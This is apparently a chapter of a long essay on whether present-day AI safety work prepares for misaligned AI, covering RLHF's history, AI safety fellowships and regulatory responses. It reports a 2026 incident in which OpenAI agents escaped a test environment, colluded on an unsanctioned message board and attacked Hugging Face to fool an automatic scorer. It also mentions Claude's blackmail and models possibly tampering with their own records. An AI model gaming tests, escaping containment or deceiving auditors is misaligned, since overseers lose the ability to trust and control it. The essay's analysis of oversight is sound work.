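Paul Christiano worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He never expected the simple version to be enough for advanced AI. He thought people would find it hard to judge the consequences of such a system's actions, and that the system might behave well throughout training and then act against its overseers too fast for anyone to respond. He wanted to work on those problems, but most of the machine learning researchers he talked to thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in how it might fail later.

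In early 2023 he defended the work, arguing mainly that researchers have to build basic solutions before they can study harder problems. An argument that RLHF would eventually fail persuades few people if nobody has built it or seen it fail. Once it exists, researchers can find out how it fails. This part of his case has held up well. Anthropic's researchers could trace Claude's blackmail to gaps in its harmlessness training only because they had a trained model to examine.

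Christiano also pointed out that more ambitious proposals reuse components of RLHF. AI debate, for example, replaces the raters' choices with a judge's verdicts, but the systems still have to learn from a few expensive judgements. This benefit came more slowly than he hoped. Most of the follow-up ideas did not work well on GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020, and debate needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected to give interesting results. He finds this delay the most compelling argument against his work's impact, since researchers could have spent those years on methods that suited small models and returned to RLHF later.

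Christiano's last reason was skill. He thinks people who have never put an idea into practice are too quick to dismiss complicated plans as unworkable, whereas engineers can often build complicated things in small steps. Experience with RLHF would therefore help with later methods, even very different ones. A research community that avoided everything useful to customers might do no engineering at all, and would be badly prepared when it had a method worth building.

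The people around Christiano went on to important work. Dario Amodei, the manager who persuaded him to use real human feedback instead of a simulation, co-founded Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who started the larger team that applied RLHF to language models, left for DeepMind. Jan Leike took over the team in 2021 and later co-led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI. But Christiano, at least, was already worried about advanced AI in 2015, so RLHF gave him practice rather than a new interest. Anthropic also now builds some of the world's most capable models. Christiano thinks the strongest argument that the work did harm is that safety-minded people helped train language models, whatever method they used.

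### Did RLHF speed up AI?

In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF. Within two months it had about 100 million monthly users. If RLHF made that possible, it had an enormous capabilities externality.

Oliver Habryka, a critic of the work, guessed that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable. He credited RLHF with most of this because he saw it as the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. When Christiano called the figure unreasonable, Habryka defended it with a calculation based on total AI investment. He put the 2023 total at $200–500 billion, guessed that it varies by about half depending on the year, and attributed half of that variation to new products. New products would then account for $50–125 billion, and ChatGPT would need to account for only 8–20% of that to reach $10 billion.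 Every step is a guess, and the total includes much of what companies like Google and Microsoft spend internally.

Once Christiano saw how broadly Habryka was defining investment, he was happy to accept the $10 billion figure, an increase of 2–5%. They still disagreed about how much time had been lost as a result.

| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| How much sooner powerful AI arrives because of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
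| Main reason | People would soon have noticed how good the models were, probably when GPT-4 came out | The new money goes more directly into building powerful AI, and big companies start to race |
| RLHF's share of the effect | Modest, because training on examples of good conversations would have worked about as well | At least half |

In his best-known estimate, Christiano guessed that all his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent while he was at OpenAI, and had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days. He called this a wild guess, and it covers only his own contribution, not the effect of RLHF or ChatGPT.

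In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, became hostile to some of its users, which provided a rough test of RLHF's commercial importance. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka concluded that the next-best methods did not produce a viable product. Others blamed poor training data, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. Sydney could also search the web, which gave people an extra way to manipulate it. The episode suggests that RLHF mattered more commercially than Christiano had thought, but too many other things differed to tell how much more.

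Christiano also argued that RLHF would have arrived without his work. He believed that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman, a specialist in reinforcement learning, would have developed RLHF or something equally good without Christiano. Habryka replied that Schulman cared about safety too, so this did not show what a company with no interest in safety would have done. Most leading developers now use RLHF, but many had first seen ChatGPT succeed with it.

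If RLHF was inevitable, its early researchers caused little of either the acceleration or the benefit, and they deserve credit or blame only for the head start. Christiano accepts this, and says the value of doing RLHF early was that researchers could start sooner on whatever came next. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* raises a similar doubt about commercially useful safety research in general, because companies might have paid for it themselves.

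Christiano also does not think that holding RLHF back would have gained much useful time. He argues that people would have underestimated AI for longer, and that investment would have jumped once they realised their mistake. He expects most of the effective safety work to happen when researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous, so he would rather have extra time then than now. He compares avoiding RLHF to opposing a simpler tax code so that people will keep resenting taxes.

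Not every improvement to RLHF is worthwhile. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023), written for governments and foundations that might support alignment research, calls that research important for both commercial and safety reasons and tries to help funders avoid its adverse effects. Christiano thinks researchers should have to name the important failure that their work addresses. His examples include tasks whose answers people can't easily judge and models that have information but don't give it to their users, and an engineer learns little about either problem by making a chatbot slightly more pleasant.

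### How many people work on AI safety?

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the field had about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research and 500 worked on governance, policy or advocacy. These figures come from a search for organisations that work on AI safety and estimates of their staff based on their websites.

The estimate sorts people by employer, so it does not show how many work on misalignment. Three groups that specialise in evaluations have 100 technical staff in total (50 at UK AISI, 31 at METR and 19 at Apollo). The same people may test whether a model helps with cyberattacks one month and test it for deception the next. According to the author, most of the technical staff work on subjects such as jailbreaks, robustness and the alignment of language models, which bear on both misuse and misalignment.

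The total could be too high or too low. The list counts the non-profit Apart Research twice and gives the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence 25 people, although someone who works there thought that perhaps a quarter of them dealt with risks from advanced AI. But it misses academics who do safety research without calling it that, and probably some Chinese institutes. A commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* noticed that the author keeps finding people who had been in the field for years. In 2022 the author thought fewer than 50 people did technical safety research in 2016, but the newer list has more than 100 for that year. Some of the apparent growth since 2022 may therefore come from better counting.

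These figures are hard to reconcile with one in *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The guide reports that nearly 1,000 former students of BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, now have full-time jobs in AI safety. BlueDot could have taught most of the field, but it seems more likely that it uses a much broader definition of an AI safety job.

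Safety staff at the leading AI companies are even harder to count. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) suggested that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, and put safety staff at about 3.4% of the workforce at four companies. The article didn't settle what counts as a safety job, and alignment researchers do very different work from the people who moderate a chatbot's users.

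A headcount allows a rough comparison between the harm from acceleration and the benefit from training. On Habryka's figures, RLHF brought powerful AI forward by at least four to eight weeks, which for a field of 1,100 people is a loss of 85 to 170 person-years of work. The four days that Christiano allows for his own contribution would mean a loss of 12. If early experience with RLHF made everyone in the field 2% more productive for five years (an invented figure), the gain would be 110 person-years, far more than the loss on Christiano's figure but within the range on Habryka's. The real loss could be larger, because the field may have grown by the time powerful AI arrives and the last few weeks may be the most valuable.

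### Where fellowship alumni go

Much of the data on training comes from MATS, a fellowship that places newcomers to AI safety with experienced researchers, usually for about twelve weeks. Most fellows study existing models, so their careers offer some evidence of what people go on to do after present-day research.

In 2024 MATS surveyed people who had taken part in its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of these, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment or in control, which means limiting the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned. Another 29% were doing alignment research independently, and one person worked on capabilities. The first two groups make up 78% of respondents, but about 85 people did not reply. The share among all participants could therefore be anywhere from 36%, if none of the people who didn't reply were doing such work, to 90%, if all of them were.

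Some alumni were hard to classify. Three said they worked on capabilities, including two who replied too late to be counted in the statistics. One described the job as "alignment and pretraining" at Anthropic, another was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which does the initial training of new models, and the third was at an incubator for start-ups that aim to improve AI safety.

MATS has since grown to 446 fellows. It says about 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety or security and around 10% have co-founded AI safety start-ups. Separate career data from the programme show eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in capabilities, a much lower ratio than the 2024 survey gave. At that ratio, MATS does more good than harm if an extra capabilities researcher does less than eight times as much harm as an extra safety researcher does good. People in the field disagree about whether that is true.

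*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* looked at more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS, and found a similar share still in AI safety, mostly at non-profits. About 30 alumni (4.5%) worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. The author judged quickly and by eye who counted as working in AI safety, and could include only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, which those who have left the field have less reason to do.

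None of these figures separates work on misalignment from work on product safety. The categories in MATS's later survey, from 2025, also overlap. In one group of 18 alumni, MATS classed 94% as working at an AI safety organisation and 100% as working at a frontier lab. Someone who studies deception at Anthropic and someone who stops its chatbot from giving bad medical advice could each be counted in both categories.

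Respondents to the 2025 survey also described how MATS had helped them. Better research or technical skills came up most often, with 32 mentions, followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). A reference can get a good researcher hired sooner without improving their research. If an equally good applicant would otherwise have got the same job, the field gains nothing from the reference.

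### Would they have done it anyway?

None of these surveys compares a fellowship's alumni with similar people who did not take part, so they cannot establish what the fellowship achieved. MATS asked its alumni to imagine not having taken part, and 78% said their publications "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened. One former machine learning engineer thought staying in the old job would have been better engineering practice. People are poor judges of how their lives would otherwise have gone, and those who enjoyed a programme are more likely to answer its surveys.

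Ryan Kidd, who directs the MATS fellowship, thinks its fellows should be compared with junior researchers who move to a city with many AI safety groups and hope that a mentor answers their emails. He says many rejected applicants are very able researchers or engineers who cannot find anything better. If he is right, the fellowship is valuable to the people it accepts. But rejected applicants may do nearly as well a year later.

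MATS could test whether its programme trains the people needed later by asking, in three years' time, what applicants who just got a place and those who just missed one are doing. MATS (2026) received about 2,200 applications for its summer programme, made about 120 offers and put 63 people on a waiting list. It also found that its choices are unreliable. In three earlier groups, scores on a coding test helped to predict who got in, but not how highly mentors later rated them. Information from application forms explained at most about a quarter of the differences in mentors' ratings. Many of the people who just missed a place must therefore have been about as promising as those who just got one, which makes them an unusually good comparison group.

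Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2018), in *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career*, used US government records on people who applied for a biomedical fellowship between 1996 and 2008, and found that the fellowships improved later research careers. This is encouraging for training programmes in general, though biomedical research is a much older profession than AI safety and has a more settled career path.

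The best individual example from AI safety is Apollo Research. Its founder, Marius Hobbhahn, paused a doctorate to join MATS in early 2023. There he decided that deceptive AI was the most serious problem and that nobody was building evaluations for it, so he started Apollo to build them. He says Apollo would definitely not exist without MATS. A single organisation like this could be worth more than dozens of ordinary careers, and that would not show in an average. Apollo also developed its skills on existing models while aiming at a future danger, which is how near-term work is supposed to help later.

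However, Hobbhahn was worried about advanced AI before MATS trained him, and this seems to be common. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by an employee of the funder Coefficient Giving, reports a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Asked for the four main influences on their careers, 25% named a university group and 20% named 80,000 Hours. A job making present products safer was not among the most common answers. Coefficient Giving found some of these people through programmes it funds, which biases the survey towards such answers, and the survey asked about influences rather than skills. Still, nothing in it suggests that ordinary product safety work leads many people to worry about misalignment.

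Near-term work may be more useful for people who already have that worry and need experience. Fellowships will train at least 2,000 AI safety researchers in 2026, many of them junior, but organisations complain that they cannot find enough senior people to supervise them. Twelve weeks of training cannot produce the kind of manager they need, but five years on a company's safety team could. Because AI systems are already good at reducing failures that benchmarks can measure, people who have learned to judge whether a benchmark is meaningful will probably stay useful for longer than people who have only learned to raise the score.

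### Settling into present problems

People also move from safety research to product work, as happened with RLHF. As the method became good enough for products, some members of Christiano's old team began applying it there and eventually formed a separate team. The researchers who stayed went on to harder questions, such as how people could use AI systems to help with parts of a task. Both groups had learned the same skills, but the product team was now using them mainly for OpenAI's customers.

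A job on a company's safety team is appealing because it offers a salary, colleagues and problems with visible solutions. Nearly a third of the MATS alumni who replied to a 2024 survey were instead doing independent research, often on short grants. One called this "incredibly grueling and lonesome", and another found the grants too stressful to continue. But someone who takes a company job for the experience may keep finding reasons to stay, and may know little about misalignment research by the time the problem becomes urgent.

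Staying in product safety need not waste a person's training for misalignment research. An engineer who spends five years improving a chatbot's safeguards can still return to misalignment, perhaps with better skills than someone who spent those years applying for grants. The benefit depends on whether people do return, and nobody seems to have published figures that follow individuals between the two kinds of work. Fellowships ask only where their alumni are now, so their figures don't distinguish people who left misalignment research for product safety from those who never left.

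Policy careers raise the same problem. One of the sceptics about second-order effects had trained for AI policy work in the European Parliament, but we can't tell from one person's account how often such jobs disappoint. Others recommend these jobs because Europe seems to have more entry-level posts in AI policy, and people could later use the experience in Washington or Beijing. Some skills would transfer, such as explaining a technical risk to a politician. But governments often hire only their own citizens for sensitive posts, and knowing how the European Parliament passes a bill is of limited use in Congress.

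## Do institutions built for present harms gain the capacity to handle misaligned systems?

Trained people can do little in a public body that has no right to see what AI companies are doing. Regulatory capacity has four parts: legal powers, access to models, technical staff and independence from the companies. Work on present harms can build all of them. For example, an agency that collects complaints about companion chatbots needs a law that covers bad medical advice, a right to see company records, skilled staff, and officials who don't depend on the company for money or their next job.

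Handling a misaligned system could require something different from each part of these institutions. The system might do damage inside a company before anyone sells it, when product laws may not apply. The evidence might be in training records that customers never see. Investigators would have to study a system that may be hiding its conduct, and would depend on its developer for much of what they know.

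When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, regulators, legislators and outside evaluators had to respond with the powers and staff they already had.

### The Hugging Face incident

The agents were taking a cybersecurity test when they escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The attack peaked between July 11 and July 13 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's data were affected. It first found evidence on July 20 that its own agents were responsible.

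OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to limit the harm from misaligned models, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat on the test, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI had not released.

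The investigation also corrected the first accounts of the agents' motive. In July, The Decoder had reported that they broke in to steal solutions to the test. The investigators read the agents' written reasoning and found that the agents could already produce the answers. Most had broken in to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting answers obtained by cheating. Hiding the solutions better would therefore have been a poor remedy.

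These agents were misaligned, but they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, and they left a long written record. This made them an easier case for institutions than a system trying to mislead its developers would be.

### Old laws and a new kind of accident

Members of Congress first responded with questions. In September, Sen. Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter asking OpenAI to list every incident in which its agents had escaped containment, and to say whether it had restricted what METR and Redwood could see. Senator Josh Hawley opened his own investigation, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face*. A letter from one senator has no legal force, so a company can answer it as vaguely as it likes.

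The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, used its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices to investigate AI companies, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, October 2026). In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in a probe that began over the summer. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, CBS News, October 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

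Under that power, a practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it is likely to cause them substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Neither test is limited to a particular technology. The FTC had long used the power against misleading advertisements, and in the early 2000s it began using it against companies with careless data security, including poor password protection. A federal appeals court upheld this use in 2015 in a case against the hotel group Wyndham.

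The deception test fits AI companies well, because the FTC can show that a company overstated its safeguards to customers without understanding why a model misbehaved. The unfairness test, which protects consumers, fits the Hugging Face attack less well. The main model was not on sale, and the immediate victim was a business. The FTC could argue that the attack put the data of Hugging Face's users at risk, but that would stretch the test to cover an accident caused by a third party.

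The FTC's remedies are also uneven. It usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, but it can obtain an order that requires regular outside assessments, and its data-security orders often last twenty years. An order like that would suit an AI company if the assessors knew what to look for.

California instead sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026). Courts have long considered whether companies should have foreseen accidents, and they can do so here without deciding whether an AI agent has goals. OpenAI has conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and METR had already documented dozens of incidents at the major AI companies.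 But foreseeability is easiest to prove for failures that resemble earlier ones. A company whose model failed in an entirely new way would have a better defence, even if the model did far more damage.

Criminal law is the worst fit for misaligned systems. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) argues that the same acts would be a felony if a human committed them. But the main US computer-crime law punishes people who intentionally enter a system without authorisation. OpenAI's staff did not intend the break-in, and a court cannot imprison an AI agent.

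Existing powers were thus most useful for getting evidence and for holding a company to its own promises. They helped officials much less in deciding how much risk a company may take with an unreleased model. Officials also used all of these powers only after the attack, which would be too late to prevent a catastrophe.

### Access before release

Investigators of present harms can often work from outside the company. To check a recruitment tool for racial bias, they can submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the results. Outside evaluators of AI models long worked similarly, testing the finished model shortly before release.

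*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. An evaluator who sees only the final product also cannot check whether a misaligned model used inside the company has corrupted its successor. Nor can they assess the many risks that depend on the company as much as on the model, for example on whether its monitors cover every place where the model runs.

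The investigation in August gave outsiders a much closer look, but OpenAI set the terms. Two METR staff and Greenblatt worked at the company for a total of six days, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reposted the opening of their report. OpenAI mostly limited them to examining the week of July 7 to July 13, although agents had been using unsanctioned message boards since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after that week. The investigation's scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, the extent of the security breach and the company's plans to prevent another.

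The investigators also could not run the main model, which OpenAI had shut down and made inaccessible even to its own researchers. In July METR had called for investigations that could establish how an agent's motives arose from its training. Such investigations require examining the training data and running the model under slightly different conditions. The investigators learned what the agents wanted by reading transcripts, but they could not test what would have made the agents behave better.

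Evaluators have since gained deeper access. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. The company wanted to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as groups that would work inside the company. The table compares three of these arrangements, including the one from August.

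| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, August | METR at Anthropic, from October | Apollo at OpenAI, from November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Three people for six days | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | About 1,300 transcripts, and conversations with staff | Internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| What the company can withhold | Confidential information, and anything out of scope | Information in agreed categories, which Anthropic interprets | Confidential information, and unconfirmed statements by staff |
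| What evaluators can say about the limits | What was out of scope, and whether important information is missing | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether it mattered | How redactions and refusals affect the conclusions |

OpenAI's other three evaluators have narrower tasks. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will review how well internal tests capture deception and manipulation in a six-week pilot, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire will study what happens inside models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

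NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed, but praised the choice of evaluators and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to do anything.

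Companies have reasons to be careful about giving outsiders access to unreleased models. Each outsider with access is another possible route for a thief, and developers have to consider theft as well as misalignment. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Still, the access has already proved useful. METR's *Updates* reports that a METR staff member and a Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. An agency that deals only with user complaints would have had no reason to test that monitoring.

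### Independence and the right to publish

Evaluators are not much use to the public if the company they evaluate decides what they may report. METR used to need companies' approval for some of its evaluation reports. In a pilot earlier in 2026, several developers gave up the right to approve reports, though METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* cautioned that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

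Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in agreed categories of sensitive information and decides what belongs in them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). These terms were soon tested in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster.

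METR was able to tell readers that the best evidence is missing. This right is valuable because readers can then place less confidence in the conclusion. But they can't check the reasoning, and have to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

The evaluators were willing to disagree with their host. On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's threshold for an early warning. A company would probably prefer not to see that published, so its publication is some evidence that the arrangement leaves METR free to judge.

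Under an unusual restriction in its terms at OpenAI, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The restriction protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes, but it also gives the company a say over testimony that may be critical of it. Staff may be cautious with Apollo anyway, since two of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October said the company had objected to how they dealt with outside safety organisations.

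In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues set out what rigorous assessment would require. Auditors should examine the whole company, including how it uses AI internally and makes decisions about safety. They should see inside models and training processes, interview staff, and choose their own measures of success. To protect their independence, they should disclose financial ties, work under standard terms so that a company can't shop around for a friendly auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry.

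The paper graded audits into four levels of assurance, placed the best existing practice at the first, and recommended the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The second level involves more private information, less reliance on the company's word and a broader view of the organisation. METR's work at Anthropic moves towards this level. OpenAI's pilots do so in part, though each pilot has a narrow scope. Both companies chose their evaluators, negotiated the terms and could decline to renew the arrangement.

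Staff at METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would gain from a larger market for audits, helped write the paper. Its proposals are nonetheless more demanding than the terms those groups have obtained. One proposal, which would help with the redactions at Anthropic, is to let auditors publish a shortened report while giving the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, to a regulator.

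At the highest level, which is not yet feasible, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. But a misaligned system could also deceive them. Financial auditors usually worry about managers falsifying the accounts, whereas an AI model might tamper with its own records. Honest employees could then give an auditor false evidence without knowing it. Rules on financial ties and waiting periods would not help with this problem.

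The Hugging Face investigators faced a version of this problem. Three people working eight hours a day for six days would have had less than seven minutes for each of the 1,300 transcripts. They used AI to do much of the reading, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had played a small part in the incident. METR estimated that this used about $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI paid for. The investigators noticed that one of the AI-written summaries failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. METR takes no payment from OpenAI for such work, but its independence now also depends on whose models it uses to investigate.

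The legal and technical parts of regulatory capacity have different origins. The FTC's power to demand documents and testimony grew out of decades of ordinary consumer protection. Much of the skill in investigating misaligned agents came from METR, Redwood and Apollo, whose founders were already worried about advanced AI. The FTC has little experience with such agents, and the evaluators who have that experience rely on companies to invite them in. This is evidence that work on present harms builds useful legal powers, but much weaker evidence that it builds the necessary expertise.

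### Government AI institutes

Governments have tried to develop expertise of their own. The three best-known bodies have different mixtures of present and future risks in their remits.

| Body | Nearer-term risks | Loss of control | Power over companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical misuse, and crimes such as fraud | A major research subject | Companies give access by agreement |
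| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and flaws in foreign models | Not among the main priorities announced in 2025 | Voluntary agreements under its 2025 remit |
| EU AI Office | Cyberattacks, weapons and harmful manipulation | One of four main risks in its 2025 code of practice | Can demand information and, since August 2026, seek fines |

The British institute began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The government renamed it in February 2025, announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and gave it a new team on criminal misuse, including AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. This moved its work on present harms from discrimination towards crime. The institute kept working on loss of control, and in 2026 it was measuring how quickly models were becoming harder to monitor.

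The US body also started as an AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025 and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", naming cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Under that wording, it is hard to justify work on a danger that nobody has yet demonstrated. The events of July 2026 would have made it easier to argue that loss of control now counts as a demonstrable risk.

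In Europe, by contrast, the AI Act began with present harms but ended up giving regulators powers over advanced AI, because legislators were still revising it when the technology changed. The European Commission's first draft, in 2021, classified AI mainly by its use and set strict rules for purposes such as recruitment. Chatbots with many uses did not fit this scheme, so legislators added rules for general-purpose models before passing the Act in 2024. The AI Office now enforces those rules, and the code of practice that helps companies comply with them explicitly covers loss of control.

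Published remits don't show how many people work on each subject, and the division between subjects is less sharp than it looks. A team that tests whether a model can help a criminal break into a bank must learn how to give an agent realistic targets while keeping it away from real ones. The same people can test whether an agent would break out of its test environment on its own. In August 2026, agents in one of the British institute's own cybersecurity evaluations took action against real people, which taught the institute the importance of keeping agents away from real targets.

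Technical skill is therefore probably the part of regulatory capacity that transfers most easily from present harms to misaligned systems, as long as the present harms involve capable agents. Expertise in measuring bias would have been much less useful in July. Technical skill is also easily lost, because ministers can quickly redirect an institute and AI companies can hire its staff.

### Agreement without shared reasons

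People who worry about present harms and people who worry about advanced AI may want the same institutions for different reasons. Stix and Maas (2021) proposed in *Bridging the gap* that they cooperate on that basis. They borrowed the term "incompletely theorized agreement" from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who noticed that judges often agree on how to decide a case without agreeing on the underlying theory. Similarly, people can support a law to protect an endangered species because they value nature for its own sake, enjoy seeing it or think God made it.

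One of Stix and Maas's examples is protecting informed public debate from manipulation by AI. People focused on the present may want this to protect the next election, while people focused on the long term may want a society that can still recognise a serious danger and act together when it comes. Both can support the same research and rules. Stix and Maas argue that the two groups are small and that a public quarrel would weaken both. They add that early choices in AI policy may be hard to reverse, so the groups could miss their chance to shape them if they wait to settle their philosophical differences.

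Responses to the Hugging Face incident fit this pattern fairly well. Hawley is a Republican and Blumenthal is a Democrat. In Tech Policy Press, Public Citizen, a consumer group that usually focuses on corporate misconduct, urged Congress to investigate. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reported that legislators from California, New York and Illinois had asked the leading companies to agree on common safety rules. According to an article from Rep. Lieu's office, six House members from both parties proposed independent security audits within days of OpenAI's disclosure, with the Commerce Department accrediting the auditors.

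An investigation is the easiest thing to agree on because it commits nobody to a view of what went wrong, but an auditor has to know what to look for. A consumer group might want audits to cover privacy and misleading claims, while someone worried about misalignment would spend the same money searching training records for signs of deception. If the law only requires "an independent audit", the company may choose whichever kind is cheaper.

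### Definitions and thresholds

One objection to building on rules for present harms is that lawmakers base their definitions on the failures they have seen. If those definitions are wrong, they can be hard to remove once companies have built their procedures around them.

The EU's AI Act has a gap of this kind because its duties generally apply to models that a company puts on the European market, and it exempts earlier research and testing. That exemption is sensible for a recruitment tool, which can't affect applicants until an employer uses it, but much less so for an agent that can attack people outside the company during a test. The code of practice partly fills the gap by asking companies to assess risks throughout development, but signing it is voluntary.

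Even rules for advanced AI can use reporting thresholds carried over from ordinary accidents. California's 2025 law on the most capable models, SB 53, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. Loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, and the agents were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer, so a company in OpenAI's position could argue that it had nothing to report. Aviation regulators learned long ago that they also need reports of near misses.

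Whether a rule counts damage per agent or across agents can matter as much as where it sets the threshold. Suppose a law requires an investigation whenever an AI agent does more than $10,000 of damage. If 700 agents each do $1,000 of damage, the total is $700,000, but no agent crosses the threshold. A drafter thinking of one faulty product might easily write the rule this way, but one who had read METR's report would add up the damage from all the agents.

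Defenders of present-day rules can reply that amending a law is easier than creating a regulator from nothing, as the history of the AI Act suggests. Even a law with a badly drawn threshold can leave behind an office with staff, legal authority and contacts at the companies. But legislators would have to return to the subject to amend the law. They may prefer to regard AI as already dealt with, and companies that have paid to comply with one set of definitions will often resist another. Rules that let a regulator update technical thresholds without a new vote would reduce the risk of being stuck with bad ones, but would give officials more discretion.

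By early December 2026, Congress had three major proposals before it and had passed none of them, as Transformer (December 2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. They differ in how well they would fit a case like the one in July:

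- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so the new regulator would have to rely more on evaluations and on its power to block a model.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. That requirement alone would not have stopped the attack, since the main model was still inside OpenAI.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

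The SAFE AI Act comes closest to filling the gaps that the incident exposed. Its evaluators would not need an invitation, and Hugging Face would not have to present itself as a consumer. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which no consumer-protection agency has had reason to do. But most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until July 2028.

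## Can safety work on present systems create false assurance?

An evaluator inside an AI company, or an official with the power to block a model, has to judge whether the evidence that the model is safe is good enough. Near-term safety work supplies much of that evidence, but it can also make people more confident than they should be, as Critch and Krueger warned in 2020 with their example of the off switch.

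Safety work on present systems can create false assurance in three ways. People can take good results on common failures as evidence about rare ones. They can train away a visible symptom and leave its cause in place. And they can respond to a safer system by using it more widely or giving it more power, so that the total risk rises even though each use is safer.

### Injury rates at BP

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP set up an independent panel at the urging of US accident investigators. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel after its chairman, former secretary of state James Baker, studied how BP managed safety at its five American refineries.

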